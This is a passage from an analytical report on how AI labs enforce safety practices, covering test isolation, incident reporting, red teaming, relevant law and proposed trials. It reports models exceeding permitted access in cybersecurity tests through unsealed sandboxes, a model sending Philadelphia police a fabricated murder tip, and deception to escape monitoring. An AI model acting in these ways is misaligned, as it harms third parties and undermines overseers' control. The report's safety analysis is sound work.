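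Anthropic's first review also had a gap. It used an AI system to search roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a batch of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found the batch, which contained the fourth incident, in August while assembling files for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

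A company could automate a check for this kind of gap by comparing the list of runs it launched with the list of transcripts it searched. Interpreting the transcripts is harder to automate. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In September, after a fuller analysis, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly and that it should not have made such strong claims so early. Anthropic's staff had the relevant transcripts when they wrote the July account, so requiring staff to read transcripts would not have prevented the mistake.

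The accounts are limited evidence. The companies wrote most of them after the event, when the causes were easier to see. The accounts also cover only failures. If an engineer at another company had noticed an open connection in May and quietly closed it, nobody would have published a report, so the accounts would leave out champions who prevented incidents.

### What the companies changed

Most of the changes are enforced procedures. The table sorts them by who or what makes the new behaviour happen.

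| Change | Organisation | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Paused tests and some training until new controls were ready | Anthropic, OpenAI | Enforced procedure |
| Software that blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person | Anthropic | Enforced procedure |
| Isolation verified before every test | Anthropic and its partners | Enforced procedure, if someone checks |
| Monitoring required for training and tests in which the more capable models use tools | OpenAI | Enforced procedure |
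| Live internet access suspended for internal tests | Anthropic | Enforced procedure |
| Staff moved to security work | Anthropic, OpenAI | Extra capacity, with some enforcement |
| White paper on running security tests safely | Irregular | Peer influence between organisations |

Neither Anthropic's August list of changes nor OpenAI's includes a new course for staff. That fits the weak results of compulsory training, but the explanation may simply be that engineers at these companies already knew a sealed environment should stay sealed and would have learned little from a course.

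The pauses were the bluntest measure. Anthropic stopped outside security tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused higher-risk training for several weeks. OpenAI also paused some training, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Neither company stopped development altogether (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). A pause prevents accidents only while it lasts, but it gives staff time to build permanent safeguards and removes the pressure to test before those are ready.

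#### Leaving less to people's judgement

Several of the new rules reduce the number of decisions that staff make under pressure. At OpenAI, people who respond to the most severe alerts have 30 minutes to establish that an alert is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. An engineer who is unsure what an alert means therefore doesn't have to argue for stopping. OpenAI has also clarified who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

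Anthropic's reviewers had dismissed real faults as false alarms, and the company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker safeguards.

Anthropic's policy on internet access moved in the same direction. In August it told partners that tests should have no internet access by default and that it would consider exceptions with them case by case. In October it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report on less serious incidents, some of which involved US government websites, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. KFBK News Radio's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026) reports that the company was also improving its monitoring.

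A blanket suspension is easy to enforce, but attackers use the internet, so a test without it may understate what they could do with a model. Anthropic had itself called in July for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against risk. If people find a rule too restrictive, they will also ask for exceptions, which someone will have to judge.

#### Promises from partners

Anthropic has resumed outside testing under its new practices for partners. It has also promised more rigorous checks on its suppliers, but its August account doesn't explain how it will confirm that a partner has verified isolation before each test.

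If the partner only reports that it has done so, the arrangement has the same weakness as Ontario's surgical checklists. Anthropic could avoid this by granting access to the model only after the partner's software sends it the result of the connection test. The check would then take the partner almost no effort, and Anthropic would not need to rely on the partner's own report.

#### The engineers who moved to security

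Anthropic redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its normal work. The effort began in April, three months before Anthropic found the incidents, so it was not a response to them. Most teams had met their criteria by early summer.

The effort had management's full backing, clear targets and a great deal of staff time, but it still missed the problem. Anthropic says it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. A top-down programme can enforce only what its designers thought to include, and these designers were looking at systems that held customer data and model weights (the files that make up a trained model). The open connection was in another company's environment, which held neither.

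The transfers might also have a peer effect, since an engineer who spends two months on security and then returns to a product team could become the person colleagues consult. Nobody has reported whether this happened.

### What a champion could have caught

Anthropic lists several measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely: checking every route to the internet before testing, watching the logs during the runs, and reviewing transcripts or network records more thoroughly. Clearer instructions to the model might also have helped. A champion could have promoted any of these.

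A champion could have helped most by asking whether anybody had tried to load a web page from the test machines. Someone in regular contact with Irregular might have asked this, and the answer would have taken two minutes to find. People often skip such questions because they assume somebody else has asked, like the code reviewers who thought security was another team's job. But the champion would have needed a role in the relationship with the supplier, because one who advised only Anthropic's own engineers might never have seen Irregular's environment.

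Someone could also have watched the runs as they happened. The harmful runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the January incident, a flaw in the set-up prevented the model from abandoning a task that had become impossible, and the run ended only when its computing budget ran out, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. Anyone who had checked the log during those hours might have seen that something was wrong.

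A champion who read transcripts afterwards would have been much less likely to find the problem. Six of the 141,006 runs in the first review were harmful. If a champion had read 500 runs chosen at random, the chance of seeing at least one harmful run would have been about 2% (500 × 6 ÷ 141,006). Reading every run at one a minute, eight hours a day, would have taken 294 working days. A connection test avoids this problem because it detects the fault itself, whether or not a model has done any harm with it.

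Champions therefore look most useful at the start and end of a test. At the start, a respected engineer can question whether the plan makes sense and whether the partner has understood it. At the end, she can look into a result that seems odd but has set off no alert. In between, software is faster and more consistent.

Influence between companies did play a part. No rule required Anthropic to search 141,000 old transcripts. It began its review because OpenAI had published an account of its own failure, and it urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's example probably also made disclosure less embarrassing. This is closer to an opinion leader's influence than to a mandate, although it took a serious accident to set it off.

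### Where red teaming differs

In red teaming, a team decides what to protect and from whom, invents attacks, carries them out, judges whether they succeeded, and later checks that the repairs work. Software is good at carrying out known attacks and repeating them after every change, but choosing the threat and inventing the attack still depend heavily on people.

For example, Anthropic's testing before release gave no warning of such serious behaviour. Anthropic explains that it had never run a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved using only the permitted targets. It has now added one, which software can repeat for every future model. But nobody thought of it until after the accident, and Anthropic expects that other gaps remain.

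Judging success can also be difficult. Researchers at Microsoft found serious weaknesses in the measures red teams commonly use, and in the use of one AI system to grade another's answers. Suppose one team tries 1,000 simple attacks on a chatbot and 10 succeed, while another tries 50 ingenious attacks on a second chatbot and 10 succeed. The success rates are 1% and 20%, but the second chatbot may be the safer one. If management sets a maximum success rate as a target, a team can meet it by choosing simpler attacks.

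Attacking a sandbox is an exception, because it is clear whether the model got out. Anthropic now has unreleased models try to break out of its own test environments, and OpenAI is building automated attacks that test its isolation continuously. A company can reasonably make this kind of red teaming compulsory and let software run much of it. It cannot do the same when testing whether a chatbot might harm a distressed teenager, because people must first decide what counts as harm.

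#### A central team or a widespread skill

Microsoft uses both methods. Its AI Red Team, a central group of specialists, carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, 50% more than the year before. It concentrates on new technologies and uses with a large potential impact. Microsoft also worked with ten outside firms with general red-teaming expertise, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in dangers such as biological and cyber weapons. It is building a network with 18 universities on six continents.

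Even so, the central team can examine only a fraction of what Microsoft releases. In one year the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features, about 25 for every red-team operation. The comparison is rough, because the periods don't quite match and one operation might cover several products, but it shows why a large company can't rely on specialists alone.

Microsoft spreads some of the skill through workshops on threats to AI agents, which drew more than 3,000 engineers. The workshops taught them to look for risks such as an agent misusing its tools, gaining permissions it should not have, or acting on false information that an attacker has planted in its memory. Microsoft has also made this kind of analysis part of its standard process for developing secure software, so it expects engineers to use what they learned.

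Threat modelling happens on paper, often before a system exists, while a red team attacks a working system. An engineer may find it hard to attack her own design, since she is likely to test only the weaknesses she has already thought about.

| | Central red team | Workshops for engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Published figure | More than 100 operations in 2025 | More than 3,000 attendees |
| Main strength | Experience and distance from the product | Reaches people while they are designing |
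| Main weakness | Covers few products | Attendance may not change the work |
| Unpublished | How many serious flaws it found | How many designs changed |

Without the figures in the last row, nobody outside Microsoft can tell which activity prevents more harm. It probably makes sense for the central team to handle new and dangerous systems and for ordinary teams to handle familiar attacks.

Red-team specialists could also act as opinion leaders, much as the respected doctor did in the American diabetes trial. A specialist could watch a product team attack its own system for an hour and point out what it had missed. This would teach judgement better than a slide about types of attack, though no AI company seems to have published a test of it.

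### How rigorous outsiders think company testing is

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) offers the broadest outside view. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine AI developers in the areas each expert knew best. In risk assessment, which covers how companies test their models, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind shared the highest grade, a C+. Meta received a D+, xAI a D−, and the other four companies an F. Microsoft was not among the nine.

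The experts' main complaint was that companies largely evaluate themselves. Almost none had a truly independent review of their safety tests, and one expert noted that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". Developers paid some of the outsiders who tested their models. At OpenAI, outside testing finished only after employees had been using the model widely for some time.

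These grades are the experts' informed opinions, based mostly on what companies had published, plus survey answers from five of the nine. The experts could not verify the companies' claims. The institute acknowledges that its method may undervalue safety culture, where champions' influence would be most likely to appear.

The grades were based on evidence up to 3 June 2026, before any of the summer's disclosures. Later evidence might have lowered some of them, but the six risk-assessment topics that the experts considered did not include whether companies ran their tests safely. The topics included tests for dangerous abilities, access for outside testers and rewards for people who report flaws. A company could therefore have scored well for thorough tests that it ran on machines nobody had checked.

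METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, have since investigated OpenAI's July incident and published their own report. In September, Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. This is much closer to an independent audit than the arrangements the experts criticised, but Anthropic agreed to it only after the incidents had happened.

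## Which approach suits incident reporting?

Incident reporting probably needs both approaches, for different kinds of event. Mandates suit serious harm, which usually leaves evidence that outsiders can find. Near misses often come to light only if a witness chooses to report them, and people are more likely to do so if they don't expect punishment. Nobody has shown in a good trial how much champions help with near-miss reporting. Only monitoring can find incidents that have no witness, such as the false murder tip that an AI model sent to Philadelphia police in 2026.

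### Why a reporting rule is hard to enforce

Management can order engineers to report near misses, but it can't distinguish an engineer who keeps quiet from one who had nothing to report.

Software may record that a connection was open, but it rarely records why. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, a paper on hospital reporting, argues that witnesses can describe the conditions that led to an incident, which people might otherwise quickly forget.

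Most incidents in hospitals go unreported. When researchers reviewed the notes of 1,006 admissions at one large British hospital, they found that the hospital's reporting system had captured only a minority of the incidents.

The number of reports is hard to interpret. Suppose engineers at an AI company report 10 near misses in the first half of the year and 20 in the second. If 50 near misses occurred in each half, reporting improved from 20% to 40%. If engineers reported 20% throughout, near misses doubled from 50 to 100. A manager who sees only the reports can't tell which happened. An independent count would help. For example, if the network logs show 40 open connections and engineers reported 10 of them, the reporting rate for open connections is 25%.

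One emergency department introduced its own reporting tool, and doctors' reports rose from 81 in 2009 to 561 in 2012. *Voluntary Medical Incident Reporting Tool to Improve Physician Reporting of Medical Errors* interprets this as a change in safety culture. The rise is more likely to reflect doctors being more open and the form being easier to use than a sevenfold increase in errors. But the department found it very difficult to assess whether patients were safer.

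### What has raised reporting in hospitals

Cochrane's *Are interventions to improve clinical incidence reporting effective?* summarises a 2012 review by Parmelli and colleagues, who found only four studies good enough to include, none of them randomised. Reporting rose significantly in two of the four, and the reviewers drew no conclusions for practice. More recent work has not settled the question. *Intervention to improve adverse event reporting in the emergency department* (Poku, Bayuo and colleagues, 2024) is a plan for a new review, and a separate review of maternity care looks mainly at what helps staff report or discourages them from doing so.

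The most informative study is Australian, *Evaluation of an intervention aimed at improving voluntary incident reporting in hospitals* (Evans and colleagues, 2007). It compared ten hospital units that received a package of changes with ten that did not. An earlier survey at the hospitals had found that 98% of doctors and nurses knew a reporting system existed, but only 43% of doctors knew how to get a form, compared with 88% of nurses. Staff also feared discipline, lacked time and rarely heard what happened to their reports.

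The package dealt with each of these complaints. A one-page form replaced a three-page one, and staff could also report by phone at any hour. Reports went first to a patient safety manager, because some staff worried that ward managers would use them against people. Staff could report anonymously. The researchers also ran teaching sessions and sent newsletters about what investigations had found.

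On the wards, the package produced about 60 more reports for every 10,000 days patients spent in bed, with an uncertainty range of 24 to 97. At that rate, a full 30-bed ward would file one extra report every five or six days. Emergency departments also reported more, but intensive care units did not. Most units were not randomly assigned. Reports also doubled in the comparison group's medical and surgical units, perhaps because staff moved between units and took the new habits with them.

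Because the units received every part of the intervention at once, the study can't show which part worked. Local leaders may have mattered. Doctors filed 35 reports in units whose medical head had attended a two-day workshop on investigating incidents, and 14 in units whose head had not. Heads who chose to attend probably already cared more about reporting, so this is weak evidence for champions. The researchers also offered to cover family doctors' costs and lost wages if they attended, but none did.

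#### Courses on reporting

Courses have had mixed results. In the controlled study *Effects on incident reporting after educating residents in patient safety*, a hospital taught some of its trainee doctors about safety. They filed 19 reports in the eight months before the course and 44 in the eight months after it began, and the increase lasted another eight months. Trainees who had not taken the course also reported more, so the habit may have spread between colleagues, although something else at the hospital could have caused both increases.

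In the first study, reports rose while stated intentions stayed the same. A two-day course for 33 doctors training as specialists had the opposite result. According to *Do specialty registrars change their attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards reporting incidents*, the doctors became more favourable to reporting and more inclined to do it, and this lasted six months, but they did not report more. An AI company that asks engineers after a course whether they intend to report near misses will therefore learn little about whether they will.

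### Aviation's two channels

American aviation uses both compulsory and voluntary reporting. Airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. People who work in aviation can also report hazards and mistakes, including their own, to the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

NASA runs the voluntary scheme because it has no power over airlines or pilots. It removes identifying details from reports, and the FAA can't use them to punish anyone, with exceptions such as accidents and crimes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares reporting in nine safety-critical American industries and describes this scheme as the gold standard for voluntary reporting. The scheme has received more than two million reports since 1975, roughly 40,000 a year, and has revealed hazards that no other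 source had recorded.

No experiment shows how much the FAA's reporting scheme improved flight safety, which also improved for many other reasons over the same decades. The scheme has also been hard to copy. American railways set up a similar one, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those later left because they thought it was ineffective. Having an independent operator was not enough to persuade most railway companies to join. The FAA had involved the aviation industry in designing its scheme from an early stage.

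Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would easily adopt the aviation model. Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes depend on partnerships with trade unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. Aviation is also a single industry, while a fault in a general-purpose AI system could cause harm in a bank, a school or a hospital.

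### Protection from punishment

A respected engineer can encourage reporting by describing a mistake of her own, such as leaving a connection open. But she can't guarantee that a manager won't bring up a junior colleague's mistake at his next performance review. Only management or the law can guarantee that, so a voluntary reporting scheme led by peers depends on a rule set by one of them.

A reporting mandate also needs to protect people who report their own mistakes. If a company disciplines people for the mistakes they report, they have a strong reason to hide them, even when reporting is required. The company can instead discipline people for concealing an incident and protect those who disclose one promptly. Anthropic says its investigations already avoid blaming individuals.

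In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports for use in court. *Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents* reviews another survey, in which 75% of Australian anaesthetists agreed that feedback, role models, legal protection, anonymity and clear guidelines were effective. Both surveys recorded opinions about what would work rather than what people did.

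In the Australian trial, incidents of the kinds that often implicated managers made up 17.9% of anonymous reports but only 11.7% of signed ones. However, in hospitals with only one unit in the trial, nobody filed an anonymous paper report, perhaps because staff thought colleagues would easily guess who had written one. Engineers in a team of six might have the same worry. Anonymous reports also make it harder for investigators to ask further questions.

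*Understanding Engagement With Incident Reporting Systems Among NHS Healthcare Professionals*, a British survey, suggests that doctors on visas may fear professional consequences from reporting. Engineers whose right to live in a country depends on their employer could reasonably have the same fear.

### When compulsory reporting works

The evidence for compulsory reporting mainly concerns organisations, which can't hide a serious event as easily as one person can hide a near miss. Kesari (2023), cited by Wei and Heim, studied American state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. These laws reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies took more care once they knew they would have to report any breach.

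Companies also used loopholes. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. American carmakers exploited unclear rules about which defect documents they had to hand over. One manufacturer denied that a problem affected safety and later recalled the cars because of it.

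These examples explain why regulators usually limit mandates to serious harm, which is easier to define. But serious harm is rare. In one hospital study, fewer than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. A hospital that collected only reports of major harm would learn little from the other 99% of incidents.

Incident reporting schemes that aim both to punish and to teach tend to fail, because people who expect a fine don't volunteer information. Wei and Heim found that such schemes were rare, and suggest that governments may need a separate one for each aim. A company could do the same by having its legal team handle reports of serious harm while a safety team with no say over anyone's pay collects near misses.

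### What the law requires of AI companies

In November 2025, only California, the EU, China and South Korea required incident reporting designed for general-purpose AI. New York signed its own law the following month. The table lists the main duties on developers of the most advanced models in three of these places, as lawmakers adopted them.

| Place | What developers must report | To whom | How fast |
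|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents, such as injuries after a developer loses control of a model | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in immediate danger |
| New York, from January 2027 | Safety incidents involving the most advanced models | State government | 72 hours |
| European Union | Serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption to infrastructure | The European Commission's AI Office | Without undue delay; the voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

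California also counts some events in which nobody is hurt. One example is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An open connection that an engineer finds before a test would not count. These laws therefore cover the rare, severe events for which mandates have worked elsewhere, and leave most near misses to the companies.

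No official count of reports is available yet. California's law provides for the state to publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027. Public databases collect incidents from news reports and volunteers, and most of the leading contributors to the best-known one come from civil society, not AI companies. Outsiders therefore rely heavily on what companies choose to publish.

The laws also protect some staff who speak up. In California, developers may not retaliate against employees who tell the authorities about a catastrophic danger, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person monthly progress updates. But these protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks. An engineer on another team who comes across a danger would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. In the EU, general whistleblower protections have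 applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

### What the developers prefer

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), it accepts formal reporting to governments for incidents that meet a precise threshold, but prefers voluntary sharing for near misses and early warning signs. It warns that broad compulsory rules would make useful reports harder to find and discourage companies from sharing.

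The Forum represents the companies that would have to report, so it has an interest in narrow rules. Its argument is still partly right. Voluntary schemes in other industries also focus on near misses, and Wei and Heim, who don't work for a developer, reach a similar view. But in aviation, a pilot can report a hazard to NASA without asking the airline. Under the Forum's arrangement, companies share information with one another, and an engineer whose employer prefers silence has nowhere independent to send a report.

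The Forum's members have had an agreement since March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in models, threats against them and dangerous capabilities. A badly configured test environment, like the one behind the July 2026 incidents, does not clearly fit any of these three categories. The Forum says the agreement's first year led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, but it gives no figures.

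### Speaking up inside a company

Employees judge whether reporting is safe partly by what happens to colleagues who do it. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers, as NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information.

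In CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the researchers say the dismissals will make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissals, but they could have this effect even if OpenAI's account is correct, since most colleagues can't check it either. The people most likely to champion reporting also tend to be the most visible, so a dispute involving them could discourage many others.

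A company could limit the damage by letting someone outside the management chain decide whether a dismissal was retaliation. It could also publish how many concerns staff raised in a year and what it did about them, so that employees wouldn't have to rely on rumours.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated test in which it invented and carried out tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, on a Philadelphia police website, concerned an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model filled it in, writing that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

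The model had instructions not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip, and the website marks it as spam | 0 |
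| 28 September | Anthropic discovers the tip | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 8 October | Anthropic and the police meet | 82 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

The dates come mainly from The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". They found no sign of a breach of their systems, and the tip never reached the centre that examines tips. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

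Nearly nine tenths of the delay, 72 days, came before Anthropic knew about the tip. Neither a champion nor a reporting rule could have helped during that time, because there was apparently no witness to persuade or compel. Anthropic began searching old transcripts on 23 July, five days after the tip, but that search covered cybersecurity tests, and the tip was sent during a different kind of test. Software that flagged every form a model submitted during a test could have found the tip the same day.

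Before the test, a champion might have helped by asking what the model would do if a random page had a form on it. Reports of near misses could have prompted the same question. Anthropic's review also found that a model had submitted forms on another government website. If someone had noticed an event like that earlier and told other teams, the people running this test could have barred the model from submitting forms. Anthropic has since shut down the process that produced the tip and added a validation step for future tests.

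A mandate could shorten the remaining nine days. By then Anthropic knew what had happened and whom it affected, so a company rule could require staff to notify the affected organisation within, say, three days, and a manager could easily check whether they had. After the July incidents, Anthropic began contacting the affected organisations within four days. Investigators need some time to get the facts right, but a first notice can be brief, with details to follow. Wei and Heim think governments might take this phased approach to severe AI incidents.

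The legal duties would probably not have applied, because the tip injured nobody and threatened no catastrophe. Even if California's law had applied, Anthropic would have met its 15-day limit, which runs from discovery, with six days to spare. Under the Forum's approach, an event this minor would belong in a voluntary channel between AI companies, which would not have included the Philadelphia police.

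## How could an AI organisation test which approach works for it?

A company with about 200 teams could randomly assign each team a champion, an enforced procedure, both or neither, then count how often each team follows the safety practice. Nobody seems to have published such a trial. Smaller organisations could probably find out whether an enforced procedure works, because its effect should be large, but they have too few teams to detect the modest gain that a champion usually brings.

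Such trials are unusual in software. *Advancing Evidence-Based Social Sustainability in Software Engineering* (2026) says that researchers keep inventing tools for developers but "shy away from" testing whether those tools improve real working life. It recommends randomly assigning whole teams.

### Four groups of teams

The company first asks all its engineers whom they consult about test set-ups, so that it has a nominee in every team, and then randomly assigns teams to groups. If it let teams ask for a champion, the keenest teams would get one, and the effects of their keenness would look like the champion's work. To keep the groups alike, it can sort teams into sets of four with similar work and past records, then randomly assign one team from each set to each group.

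| Practice | What the champion does | What the enforced procedure does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation discipline | Shows teammates the isolation check and shares the script | Launch software won't start a test until the check passes | Share of tests with a verified isolation check |
| Incident reporting | Talks about her own near misses and helps others to report | Software withholds a test's results until someone answers whether anything unexpected happened | Share of planted incidents that staff report |
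| Red teaming | Helps the team to understand and repair what attackers found | Release software blocks a launch until the team marks each serious finding as fixed | Share of releases whose serious findings were really fixed |

The company assigns whole teams because champions influence the people around them. Teammates also often share a sandbox, so the software can't block the sandbox for one of them and leave it open for another.

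Leaving some teams with neither a champion nor a mandate needs a justification. Hemming and Taljaard (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, argue that withholding a measure already known to work is unethical. Anthropic now wants isolation verified before every cybersecurity evaluation, including its own, so it could hardly leave a comparison group without that check. A company that has not yet settled on a rule could run such a group if another safeguard kept every test safe. For example, Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. With a block like that beneath every sandbox, a skipped check would lower a team's score without endangering anyone outside.

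### How every team gets the measure in the end

Managers may refuse to join a trial that could leave their team without the measure being tested. In a stepped rollout (or stepped-wedge trial), every team starts without the measure and teams receive it in random order until all have it. *Study on preventing adverse events in neonates (SEPREVEN)* used this design for a safety programme in neonatal intensive care, partly because every unit would eventually benefit.

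The weakness is that most data from teams without the measure comes early in the trial, and most data from teams with it comes late. Suppose a company divides its teams into four sets and gives one more set a champion at the start of each quarter after the first. The champions have no effect, but adherence rises in every team by 5 points a quarter, from 50% to 70%, because engineers keep reading about accidents elsewhere. Average adherence is 55% across all the quarters that teams spent without a champion and 65% across all those with one, so an analyst who ignored the rise over time would credit the champions with a gain of 10 points.

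The remedy is to compare teams with and without a champion in the same quarter, which in this example would correctly show no difference. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* calls this a "vertical" analysis. It works best with many teams, and Hemming and Taljaard warn that the bias is a particular problem in trials with a few very different teams.

For this reason they generally prefer a trial in which the groups stay fixed and everyone is promised the measure afterwards. An AI company could keep its four groups fixed for six months, excluding results from the first month while champions and software settle in. It could then give the remaining teams whichever measure did best, a few each month in random order, and keep counting. The fixed phase would provide the main result, and the rollout would show whether the gain appears again.

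### What to count

Actual harm is too rare to use as the trial's outcome. Anthropic initially found six harmful runs in 141,006. A trial would need about 1.1 million runs in each group to detect a halving of that rate, and more after accounting for similarities between runs from the same team.

For the isolation check, the company can use its computing records to list the tests, so that a test counts even if the team never registered it. Software run by another group then looks for a passed connection check shortly before each launch. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a guide to security experiments, similarly advises keeping measuring instruments independent of the systems under test.

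The enforced procedure should bring this figure close to 100% almost by definition, so the more interesting results would be how often people bypass the software and how close to 100% champions can get without it. Adding champions to the software could hardly raise the figure further, so any benefit from combining them is more likely to appear in reporting and repairs.

To measure reporting, a small security group plants harmless faults. It might leave a sandbox open to a decoy website that the company owns, or add a transcript in which a model tries to reach a machine outside the permitted targets. The outcome is the share of planted faults that someone reports within, say, three days. Some faults will be much easier to spot than others, so every group should get the same ones in varying order, as employees did with the fake emails in San Diego. That trial is also a model for treating staff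 fairly, because employees knew that fake emails would come but not when, and, according to Ho and colleagues, the medical centre assured them that the results would not affect their jobs.

Planted faults can't show whether engineers report their own mistakes, which they have more reason to hide.

For red teaming, central testers who don't know which group a team belongs to repeat each serious attack on the released system. A finding counts as fixed only if the attack now fails. Releases are scarce, so with 48 teams per group and two releases each, the trial could detect a rise from 50% to about 70%, but not a much smaller one.

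### How many teams the trial needs

The company should name one main outcome in advance and calculate the trial's size from it. The example here is the isolation check, with one randomly chosen test per engineer. Suppose half of those tests have a check now, and the company wants to detect a gain as large as the 10.8-point median for opinion leaders in health care. The number of people needed in each group is

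*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ is 0.50 and *p*₂ is 0.608. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that a useless measure would produce an apparent effect one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting a real gain of this size. The result is 7.84 × 0.4883 ÷ 0.01166, or about 328 people.

Because the engineers work in teams, the company must multiply that figure by the design effect. With teams of ten and a ρ of 0.05, where ρ measures how similar teammates are, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, which gives about 476 people, or 48 teams, per group. *Applications and implementation considerations for stepped-wedge designs in sub-Saharan Africa* found that only 59 of 85 reports on stepped rollouts had taken this effect into account.

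The value of 0.05 is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| ρ | Where a value like this comes from | People per group | Teams per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.037 | Italian public servants | 437 | 44 |
| 0.05 | Assumed here | 476 | 48 |
| 0.07 | Lower end for what maternity staff do | 535 | 54 |
| 0.20 | Upper end of most values in practice | 918 | 92 |
| 0.33 | Upper quartile for maternity care processes | 1,302 | 131 |

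The first value comes from *Working conditions of healthcare workers and clients’ satisfaction with care*, a workplace trial that borrowed it from an earlier study. The third is from *Intracluster correlation coefficients for the Brazilian Multicenter Study on Preterm Birth (EMIP)*, and the fourth from *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*. The last is from *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials*, which explains that measures of what staff do vary more between workplaces than patients' health does. An isolation check measures what staff do, so 0.05 may well be too low. A company can estimate its own ρ from a few months of logs before it commits.

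At 0.05, a test with four groups needs 192 teams, or 1,920 people. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), but many of them never run a test. A company of that size might have to compare only two groups, champions and no champions, which takes 96 teams. Microsoft, where more than 3,000 engineers attended workshops on threats to AI agents, could probably run all four groups.

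Even 192 teams would leave some questions open. Comparing each of the three measures with no measure gives the company three chances of a false positive. Ho and colleagues addressed the same problem by dividing the 5% significance level by three, which would raise the requirement here from 48 to 64 teams per group. To test Lomas's idea that a leader and a rule strengthen each other, with a bonus of 10.8 points beyond their separate gains, the company would need about twice the original 48 teams per group.

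A laboratory with 100 engineers in ten teams could split them into two groups of five teams. The smallest rise in adoption it could detect would be from 50% to about 80%, and even that is optimistic with so few teams. An enforced procedure might produce a rise that large, but a champion probably would not.

### What could distort the result

Champions may influence the comparison teams. If those teams picked up a third of the gain, the difference between the groups would shrink from 10.8 points to 7.2, and the trial would need about 107 teams per group instead of 48. *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (2026), an experiment on saving resources in student dormitories, placed friends who enrolled together in the same group. A company could similarly assign pairs of teams that work closely together to the same group. With 20 people in each pair, the trial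 would need 64 teams per group if ρ stayed at 0.05, compared with about 107 if a third of the gain spread.

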